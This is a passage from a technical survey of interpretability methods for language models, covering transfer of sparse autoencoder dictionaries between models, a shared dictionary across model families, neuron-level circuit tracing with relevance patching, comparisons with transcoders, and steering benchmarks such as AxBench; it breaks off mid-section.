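$$W'_{\text{dec}} = P_{\uparrow} W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = P_{\uparrow} b_{\text{dec}} + b_{\uparrow}$$

If B were A with its residual stream rotated by $R$, perfect maps would be $P_{\uparrow} = R$ and $P_{\downarrow} = R^{\top}$, and the formulas would give the rotated dictionary described earlier. In the two-dimensional example, the rotated activation (−1.7, 2.6) would map back to (2.6, 1.7), the encoder would again output (2, 0, 1), and the reconstruction would be as accurate as on the original model.

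Real models are not rotations of each other, and the transferred dictionaries were much worse than the originals:

| From | To | FVU on original model | FVU after transfer | Loss increase on original model | Loss increase after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

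Part of the reason is that the new dictionary can read and write only as many dimensions as the small model has. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so the dictionary cannot read or write a quarter of the larger model's dimensions.

The transferred dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M from both random and transferred weights. The transferred start took 30% to 50% less compute to explain around 90% of the variance, including the compute for fitting the maps. They estimate that fitting the maps takes about 1% as much compute as a full SAE training run. The calculation leaves out running the two language models to produce activations, and it assumes that someone has already trained the small model's SAE. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more compute than it saves. In the approximate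 curves they fitted, error fell more slowly with added compute when training began from transferred weights, so the advantage would probably shrink in longer runs.

Chen and colleagues tested interventions mainly with fitted directions. For each language, they computed the average difference between Gemma 2 2B's activations on that language and on English, mapped this direction to Gemma 2 9B, and used it to make the larger model answer English prompts in that language. The mapped German direction produced German answers to 83% of prompts, compared with 85% for a direction computed on the larger model itself. For Greek, the rates were 4% and 87%. Mapped directions tended to work better for languages that are more common in web text, presumably because the maps were trained on more text in those languages. The comparison is noisy, though, since the rates for French were 69% with the mapped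 direction and 9% with the larger model's own.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the chat versions of the two models, using directions for following instructions, such as a required format. The results were weaker. They suspect that the maps handled the chat markers badly, since these markers do not occur in ordinary web text. If so, a map fitted on one kind of text can fail on the tokens that matter for controlling a chat model.

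The only intervention on dictionary features involved a single feature in GPT-2 small that makes an attention head attend to the first token, which effectively switches the head off. Chen and colleagues mapped this feature to GPT-2 medium and found a head there that also attended less to the first token when they removed the feature's contribution to it. But the feature had the opposite effect on another head, and they could not explain why.

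One test on the GPT-2 pair measured whether each feature favours the same next tokens in both models. By this measure, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A transferred dictionary can therefore score well on average even if it has lost the concept a researcher wants to study.

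### One dictionary for several model families

A map between two models has to be fitted again for every new pair. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) avoided this in *One Adapter Pair per Model* by connecting every model to one shared space, where a single SAE serves them all. They built the space from Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, and later added OLMo-2-7B.

Kim and colleagues first ran the four models on the same texts. They recorded activations from the middle layer of each model, but only where all four had a token ending at the same character, because the models' tokenizers split text differently. They then rescaled the activations and reduced the correlations between dimensions.

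Each model then received two adapters, linear maps into and out of a shared 3,072-dimensional space. Two small nonlinear networks, used by all the models, complete the mapping in each direction. During training, the system had to reconstruct each model's activation from that model's vector in the shared space and from the other three models' vectors. Another loss term pulled together the vectors that different models produced for the same text and pushed apart those for different texts.

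Kim and colleagues then froze the space and trained one SAE on vectors from the four models, without labels for which model each vector came from. It has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. To add OLMo, they trained only two new adapters, using 100,000 positions in unlabelled text. The target for each position was the average of the four original models' vectors. The results were nearly as good with 10,000 positions.

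The features did keep much of their meaning across models. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, and pairs that included OLMo shared about as many as the others. For example, one feature responded to nationalities in Llama, SmolLM2 and OLMo, though Kim and colleagues chose it from a group of features with high agreement.

The SAE's FVU was between 0.132 and 0.145 for the four original models and 0.106 for OLMo. These figures measure error in the shared space, after the adapter has already discarded part of the activation, so OLMo's lower figure does not mean that the dictionary fits it best. OLMo's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, more than the shared space, and sending its activations through the adapters and back without the SAE already leaves 27% of the variance unexplained.

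The effect on predictions is a fairer comparison. For each model, Kim and colleagues also trained a separate SAE of the same size on the same amount of data, and measured how much each kind of reconstruction increased the prediction loss:

| Model | Loss increase with shared SAE | Loss increase with the model's own SAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.268 | 0.090 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.349 | 0.061 | 5.7 |
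| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 3.6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.189 | 0.082 | 2.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.128 | 3.1 |

Kim and colleagues describe the shared SAE as retaining 94% to 99% of the usefulness of a separate one. The bottom of their scale is the loss with the whole activation set to zero. Zeroing it increases the loss by 4.5 to 8.7, so even a mediocre reconstruction gets a high score.

Before building the space, Kim and colleagues rejected five of nine candidate models because a linear map could not reliably match their activations to Llama's. The map found the right match among 4,096 texts less than 5% of the time for the rejected models (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), compared with at least 98% for each of the other four. The exclusion of Gemma 3 matters to anyone hoping to reuse its large set of dictionaries on other models. A more flexible map might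 still connect the rejected models, but they did not try one in this experiment.

Adapters and stitching maps also have to be fitted to each new model, but they are smaller than dictionaries. For a model with $n$ dimensions and a shared space with $D$ dimensions, a pair of adapters has $2nD$ weights, while a dictionary with $M$ features has $2nM$. With $D = 3{,}072$ and $M = 32{,}768$, the adapters are a little under a tenth of the dictionary's size. Fitting them also takes far less text. But each pair connects only one layer, so covering a whole model would require a pair of adapters and a shared space for every layer.

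Steering through the shared space is also less simple than steering with an ordinary dictionary. Suppose $E$ and $D_m$ are the complete paths into and out of the space for model $m$. To raise a feature with direction $d_i$ by $\delta$, one could compute

$$h' = h + D_m(z + \delta\, d_i) - D_m(z), \qquad z = E(h)$$

This keeps whatever the adapters and SAE failed to reconstruct. However, $D_m$ includes a nonlinear network, so the resulting change in the model, including its direction, depends on the current activation, whereas a feature in a stitched dictionary always pushes in the same direction, $P_{\uparrow} d_i$. Kim and colleagues did not test what clamping a feature in the shared space does.

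### From reconstruction to intervention

Only two of these six studies intervened on features with a transferred dictionary, and one of them did so for a single feature.

| Study | Transfer | Interventions after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Dream-7B, base to instruction-tuned | None |
| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma models to pruned copies | None |
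| Gupte and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B to a pruned copy | Ablating features and editing attributes |
| Chen and colleagues | Smaller to larger models in one family | Ablating one feature; steering with fitted directions |
| Kim and colleagues | Four model families to a fifth | Inserting whole activations from another model; none on features |

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that interventions will work. A reconstruction adds up all the active features, so errors in some can cancel errors in others, and a few strong features may account for most of the variance. An intervention depends on one decoder direction and often pushes activations further along it than they normally go. If transfer distorts that direction, the reconstruction may barely change, but clamping the feature could have a different effect.

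In Gupte and colleagues' results for the MLP output, the SAE with better reconstruction was worse for interventions. An SAE trained on the pruned model explained 75% of the variance. Setting a quarter of the original SAE's weights to zero, which takes little compute, produced an SAE that explained only 63%. Yet this second SAE scored higher on all six RAVEL attributes, averaging 0.57 against 0.36. This doesn't prove that reusing an SAE is better than retraining one, because the new SAE may have been poorly trained in some way that reconstruction does not reveal.

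Successful readouts are also weaker evidence than successful interventions. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers on shared vectors from the four original models and applied them unchanged to OLMo. The classifier labelled "refusal" ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 97% of the time, but the OLMo model was a base model with no training to refuse. The result shows that information about harmful requests transfers, but not whether a transferred feature could make a chat model refuse or comply.

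The same researchers replaced a model's activation at the last token with one translated from a different model. The receiving model still predicted its usual next token 72% to 88% of the time, which suggests that the translated activations are usable. However, it kept its own activations for all the earlier tokens, and these may have supplied much of the information it needed.

Borobia and colleagues also ablated features, in a separate experiment with SAEs they had trained themselves. They found that removing a feature changed the output by almost the same amount, within about 1%, whether or not the feature had survived pruning. They concluded that survival does not predict a feature's importance. But they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, without adding the reconstruction error back. If they compared the result with the untouched model's output, most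 of the change probably came from the reconstruction error, which is the same whichever feature is removed.

A direct test would be to intervene on the same feature in both models and compare the effects. Chen and colleagues did this only for the attention feature in GPT-2.

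## Tracing computations with neurons and attention heads

Every open model has neurons and attention heads, so researchers can study them without training a dictionary or transferring one from another model. Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning traced computations in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had no transcoders for the 32-billion-parameter model, so they could only measure its behaviour.

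It is less clear whether components work as well as learned features for finding the circuit that produces a behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues argued for transcoders partly by saying that an interpretable feature usually combines very many neurons, so a circuit of neurons would be too large to study. Work published in 2026 challenges that argument, at least for simple tasks and the later layers of a model.

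### Patching one component at a time

Take two sentence openings that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent". A model should continue the first with "are" and the second with "is". Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit, and the difference

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is})$$

measures how strongly it prefers the plural. To test a head, a researcher runs the model on "The parents" but replaces that head's output with its output on "The parent". If $m$ falls sharply, the head carries information about number. If $m$ hardly changes, the head may be irrelevant, or other components may make up for the change. The same procedure works for a neuron.

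Patching gives the exact effect of each replacement, but every replacement requires another run of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has a manageable 1,024 attention heads, but it also has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers). Patching each neuron separately at each token of a five-token prompt would take more than two million runs.

### Scoring every neuron with one backward pass

Attribution patching estimates these effects from gradients. A gradient is a slope: it gives the change in the output for a small change in some internal value. The backward pass, the same algorithm that developers use to train models, computes the gradients for every neuron at once. Let $v(x)$ be a neuron's value on the original input and $v(x')$ its value on the altered one. The estimated contribution of the difference is

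$$\bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The estimate can be badly wrong, because a slope describes only small changes. For example, if a neuron acts through a function that is flat at both values and steep in between, its estimated effect is zero even though replacing the value changes the output. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope at several points between the two values. It needs a backward pass for each point and can still be noisy in deep models.

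Relevance patching, or RelP, avoids the averaging. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues presented it in *RelP* (2025), and Arora, Wu and colleagues developed the same method independently in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The model runs forwards as usual. For the backward pass, RelP treats parts of each nonlinear step as constants, fixed at their values on the current input:

| Step | Calculation | What RelP changes |
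|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | Holds the denominator fixed |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk}\,v_k$ | Holds the attention weights $A_{qk}$ fixed |
| Activation function (SiLU) | $g\,\sigma(g)$ | Holds $\sigma(g)$ fixed |
| Product of the MLP's two projections | $g\,\sigma(g) \times u$ | Halves the gradient |

Normalisation and attention then become linear, so their slopes are the same everywhere and one backward pass is enough.

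The halving corrects for double counting. A neuron in Llama has the value $h = s\,g\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two projections of the MLP's input and $s = \sigma(g)$ is the part that RelP holds fixed. Multiplying each projection by its gradient and adding the results gives

$$g\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} + u\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = s\,g\,u + s\,g\,u = 2h$$

Without a correction, the score would double every time it passed back through an MLP. For example, with $g = 2$, $u = 3$ and $s = 0.88$, the neuron's value is 5.28, but the two terms add up to 10.56. Halving each term gives 2.64 + 2.64 = 5.28, so the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

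Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with actual patching in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. They used 100 prompts where the model must work out which of two people receives something. RelP's scores tracked the true effects more closely than those of ordinary attribution patching, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

With the attention weights held fixed, the scores show what a head passes on from the tokens it attends to, but not why it attends to those tokens. Transcoder circuits have the same limitation. Hanna and Ameisen note that the effects in their circuits are exact only if the attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed.

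### Subject–verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used RelP to compare neurons with Llama Scope's SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a standard benchmark of subject-verb agreement with four sentence templates. In the simplest template, "The parents" calls for "are". In others, a distracting noun or clause separates the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have".

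For each template, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the $k$ units with the highest scores. They set the rest to their average values and tested the result on 40 new pairs. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the intact model's preference for the right verb, $m(C)$ is the preference with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every unit at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also made the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact, which should bring the score down to 0.

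Circuits built from MLP activations, the values $h$ before the down-projection, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. Each output coordinate mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer, so these coordinates have no special status. Earlier circuit studies had used them as the neuron baseline for learned features, and therefore underestimated how well neurons work as circuit components.

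SAE features gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP activations when integrated gradients supplied the scores, but the difference disappeared with RelP. The circuits were nearly perfect on both tests with about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron on two tokens as two units. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Each comparison covered only one kind of unit, so the attention heads worked normally while most neurons were held at their averages. Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results, and wider SAEs did not produce much smaller circuits.

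Some of the neurons have a clear grammatical role. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 30 responds to singular pronouns such as "it". The neurons' automated descriptions are less reliable. For example, a neuron in layer 19 has negative values on plural subjects such as "they", but the description of those values mentions only direct references to objects or concepts.

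Agreement is an easy case for circuit tracing. The two sentences in a pair differ in one word, and the answer depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural. If the average activations come from sentences with the same template, the ablated neurons still supply everything those sentences have in common, including that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons only have to supply the number.

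Arora and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by scoring units without the altered sentences. Circuits built from neurons could again be considerably smaller than those built from the other kinds of unit. But the sentences came from the same templates, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text, where nobody knows in advance which property matters.

A short list of neurons also doesn't show how they interact. When the researchers traced connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and have since built a pipeline to group and describe neurons automatically.

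### Capitals and sums

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had used a cross-layer transcoder to find features for both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers read the neurons' descriptions, chose 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the values in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top prediction in the expected way. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top prediction.

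One neuron in layer 23 accounted for much of the "say a capital" step. Changing its value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that a single neuron can control one step of a computation. The evidence for the whole circuit is much weaker, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand and already knew from the Anthropic study which groups to look for.

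Their work on addition relied less on judgement. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose scores separated sums by their last digit. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. AUROC is the probability that a random sum ending in the digit scores higher than a random sum that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 or 1 means the neuron separates the two groups well.

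As a check, they repeated the search for remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found strong matches only for 2 and 5, which both divide 10, and for 4, where the match was a neuron already found for 2. If the search were only finding patterns in noise, it should have found strong matches for other divisors too. The automated descriptions would not have led anyone to these neurons. For example, the description of a neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 is about years in discussions of US presidents.

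### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, part of a transcoder's success may come from the neurons whose combined output it is trained to reproduce. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

To compare a neuron with a transcoder feature, they first had to find the direction that the neuron reads. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to 1 and the neuron's value is roughly $g\,u$. Its gradient with respect to the MLP's input is then about

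$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

where $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ are the weights that produce $g$ and $u$. If $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, this points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for positive values and one for negative. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

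With the stricter threshold, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of the active features in the second half of each model's layers, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. With the looser threshold, they made up between 38% and 83% two-thirds of the way through the models. They are a much smaller share of the dictionaries, but fire more than ten times as often as other features. They are usually less common in early layers, where transcoders may add more.

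The remaining features seem to capture little of how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this response with the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes from every input to every output. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. This is a reason to doubt causal claims based on those other features, but the measurement covers small changes, and ablating or clamping a feature is usually a large change.

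A case study on addition tested ablation directly. Earlier work had located much of Llama 3.1 8B's ability to add in 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 features in a Llama Scope transcoder that write most strongly to the same part of the MLP's output:

| Units ablated | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 transcoder features | 30.6% |
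| The 63 features most similar to the neurons | 75.2% |

Ablating 28 neurons did slightly more damage than ablating three times as many features. The other 24 features had no noticeable effect when ablated alone, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But ablating them along with the 63 lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, so they seem to matter in combination.

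Neuron tracing also worked on a less artificial behaviour. When its answers to impossible puzzles are rejected several times, the chat version of Gemma 3 27B often writes replies that sound distressed. Shabalin and Piotrowski fitted a direction for this distress, traced its influence through the neurons, and had a language model filter the candidates, which left 41 neurons. Multiplying the output weights of these neurons by −4 reduced the share of clearly distressed conversations from 66% to 31% and did not change the model's scores on two general benchmarks. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not try the same edit with transcoder features.

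### Where transcoders do better

Neurons rarely represent very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers for the unit that best detected each one. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each unit contained its phrase.

| Model | Units | Phrases in the top text |
|---|---|---|
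| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope 2 transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Matryoshka TopK transcoder | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

The advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. A Matryoshka transcoder, which is also trained to reconstruct the output from smaller portions of its dictionary alone, found eight times as many phrases as a plain one. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons per layer, did nearly as well as the Matryoshka transcoder.

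These results also weaken a finding that favours neurons. On 113 classification tasks, such as recognising toxic text, the best single neuron matched or beat the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested. But simple classifiers could also use neurons to detect the two-word phrases almost perfectly (mean AUROC 0.988), even though those neurons fired most strongly on something else. A neuron can therefore do well as a classifier without representing the concept.

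Neurons also mix meanings at lower activations. In one test, a language model saw ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to. When all the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, it was about as accurate for neurons in Gemma 3 4B as for transcoder features. When the excerpts covered the whole range of activations, it was noticeably less accurate for neurons. Clamping a neuron on a token where it is mildly active therefore risks changing something unrelated to the neuron's description.

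Transcoders can separate some of these meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate, each of which also responds to other things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red.

The last advantage concerns attribution graphs, which show how strongly each unit influences later units and the output. A graph's replacement score is the share of influence that passes through its units rather than through error terms, which account for whatever the units miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that with 10 to 100 active units per token, the range most useful in practice, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than the same number of neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

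For MoE models, they recommend against using transcoders. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features would have room for only one positive and one negative copy of each. The transcoder they trained on such a layer matched only about a quarter of the neurons. Neuron tracing runs on MoE models, but the results are preliminary.

### Why Anthropic found that neurons do worse

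The two 2026 papers seem to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that neurons were worse than transcoders at reproducing both the MLP's output and the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who both have ties to Anthropic, got the same result on Gemma 3 4B when they replaced each MLP with its most active neurons and changed nothing else.

In every model tested, the trained correction matrix described earlier reversed the result for predictions, measured by KL divergence, but not for FVU. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Part of the original problem was probably scale, because Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output, and removing most of the neurons disrupts this normalisation in a way that a single matrix can easily repair.

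The comparison is not quite even because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas the standard transcoder loss contains only reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. Transcoders might also improve with a short round of training on KL divergence. Still, the result shows that a small set of neurons preserves most of what matters for predicting the next token.

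Arora and colleagues also object that Ameisen and colleagues chose neurons by how active they were and did not report results from running their own gradient-based tracing on neurons. Choosing by activity may include neurons that have no effect on the answer and miss weakly active ones that decide it.

The findings are also compatible because they concern different tasks. In a replacement model, a few units must substitute for the whole MLP. Circuit tracing with neurons only ranks the neurons and keeps the original MLP, so there is no reconstruction error. Neurons can therefore be good enough for finding what to ablate even if they are a poor replacement for the MLP without a correction.

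Neither paper shows that neurons match a large cross-layer transcoder like the one Ameisen and colleagues built. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs in the agreement test, and their capitals study used a different model from Anthropic's. Shabalin and Piotrowski worked almost entirely with single-layer transcoders.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), compared methods on four tasks and five models. One half of the benchmark evaluates methods for finding the components and connections a model needs for a task. The other half evaluates methods for finding where the model stores a particular variable, such as an intermediate result. It tests each proposed location by changing the variable there and checking whether the output changes as expected.

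In the benchmark's second half, the best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace for each variable. SAE features did no better than what the benchmark calls "neurons", which are the raw coordinates of an activation vector, not MLP neurons in the sense above. The result is therefore evidence against SAEs, but not evidence for tracing with MLP neurons.

When researchers already know which variable they are looking for, a small artifact fitted to that variable works better than a large general one. Later entries improved on the original methods, again by fitting more to each variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods were substantially better at locating variables. Combining several methods and discarding components with unstable contributions helped in finding circuits.

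RelP does well in the first half of the benchmark, but not clearly better than a simpler method. Arora and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Method | What it scores | Average distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Connections | 0.08 |
| RelP | Connections | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | Connections | 0.10 |
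| Attribution patching | Whole components | 0.45 |
| Random choice | Connections | 0.74 |

RelP is described as the best method on the benchmark, but on average it ties with ordinary attribution patching. The benchmark's components are attention heads and entire MLP layers, so RelP may have more of an advantage over attribution patching for single neurons. Scoring the connections between components worked much better than scoring whole components, probably because a component's output can matter to one later component and not to another.

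### What attention heads can isolate

Attention heads move information between tokens, so they are the natural unit for finding where that happens. To predict the verb after "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to move the grammatical number of "secretaries" to the position where it makes the prediction. Patching heads one at a time shows which heads do this, and there are few enough to test them all without gradients. Researchers can also patch a head's attention weights separately from the information it copies, to find out whether the head matters because of where it attends or what it copies.

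Patching an attention head cannot separate the different kinds of information the head copies at the same time. The head's output is a vector that might carry the subject's grammatical number along with its meaning and its position in the sentence. Replacing that output with the head's output on another input changes whichever of these differ between the two inputs. Patching seems to isolate grammatical number only when the researcher has chosen two sentences that differ in nothing else. With ordinary text, where no such pair exists, patching can show that a head matters but not what it contributes.

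If the dictionary has a suitable learned feature, that feature can isolate one concept without a matched pair of prompts. But transcoders cover only the MLPs, so splitting a head's output into features requires an SAE trained on attention outputs, such as those in Gemma Scope. DAS could also find a suitable direction within a head's output, but it would need examples for every concept.

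## Steering with learned features and with directions fitted on demand

Steering changes what a model writes, whereas circuit tracing explains what it already does. In AxBench, the benchmark that most later work responds to, the two main fitted directions steered better than dictionary features, and prompting steered better than any of these.

### Where a steering direction comes from

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, steered with dictionary features and with most fitted directions by making the same edit at every token:

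$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Here $h$ is an activation in the residual stream, $w$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. The methods differ in how they obtain $w$.

The difference in means, which AxBench calls DiffMean, is

$$w \propto \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

where $H^+$ holds the activations from texts that express the concept, and $H^-$ those from texts that don't.

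Rank-1 representation fine-tuning, or ReFT-r1, trains $w$ to detect the concept and to produce it. It gives each token a detection score, $a_i = \max(0,\, h_i \cdot w)$, and then adds $w$ to every token with a strength equal to the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Bigl(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} a_j\Bigr)\, w$$

Training adjusts $w$ so that this edit makes example texts containing the concept more probable. It also penalises detection scores outside the top $k$, which keeps the detector selective. After training, the researcher adds $w$ at a chosen strength, as with DiffMean.

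For a dictionary feature, $w$ is the decoder direction. Wu and colleagues added this direction in their main experiment and tested clamping separately. On most tokens the feature is inactive, and clamping it to $v$ has the same effect as adding $v$ times its direction. Clamping adds less where the feature is already active.

### The AxBench scores

Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31) because these models already had dictionaries. For each of the four model-layer pairs, they sampled 500 concepts from the automated labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included it, and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary replies served as negative examples. They trained the fitted methods on these 144 examples.

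To test steering, they gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. A language model judged each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. Five of the instructions were used to choose the best steering strength for each concept, and the reported score comes from the other five.

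The table also includes prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and three kinds of fine-tuning. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weight matrices, and LoReFT trains a small edit to its activations. The detection score is the AUROC for distinguishing texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, averaged over the four sites.

| Method | Average steering | Average detection | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
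|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.165 | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
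| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Principal component of differences (LAT) | 0.127 | 0.712 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.105 | 0.652 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

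The low averages mean that most steered replies scored zero. The judge gives whole marks, so any reply scoring above zero gets between 1 and 2. An average of 0.165 therefore implies that between 8% and 17% of the replies steered with SAE features scored above zero. The range is 12% to 24% for DiffMean and 45% to 89% for prompting.

DiffMean has a modest lead over SAE features. The lead comes mostly from the earlier layer of each model and nearly disappears at layer 31 of the 9B model. In a concept-by-concept comparison with SAE features, counting ties as half a win, DiffMean won 58.7% of the time and ReFT-r1 won 81.8%. ReFT-r1's score is therefore the stronger evidence against dictionary features, and the method needs the same 144 examples and costs under a cent per concept.

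Taking the concepts from the SAEs' own labels can put the SAEs at a disadvantage. If a label is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on a concept it doesn't represent, while every fitted method learns the concept from correct examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explains part of the SAEs' poor result. They tried to correct for this by picking, for each concept, the feature whose activations best separated the training examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

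The evidence is more mixed on narrower tasks. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions in its code. In that experiment, SAEs offered the best available trade-off between controlling this behavior and preserving the model's other abilities.

### Better labels and selected features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench understated what SAEs can do because its features had poor labels. They replaced the automated labels with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For each feature they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then scored the match between feature and tag:

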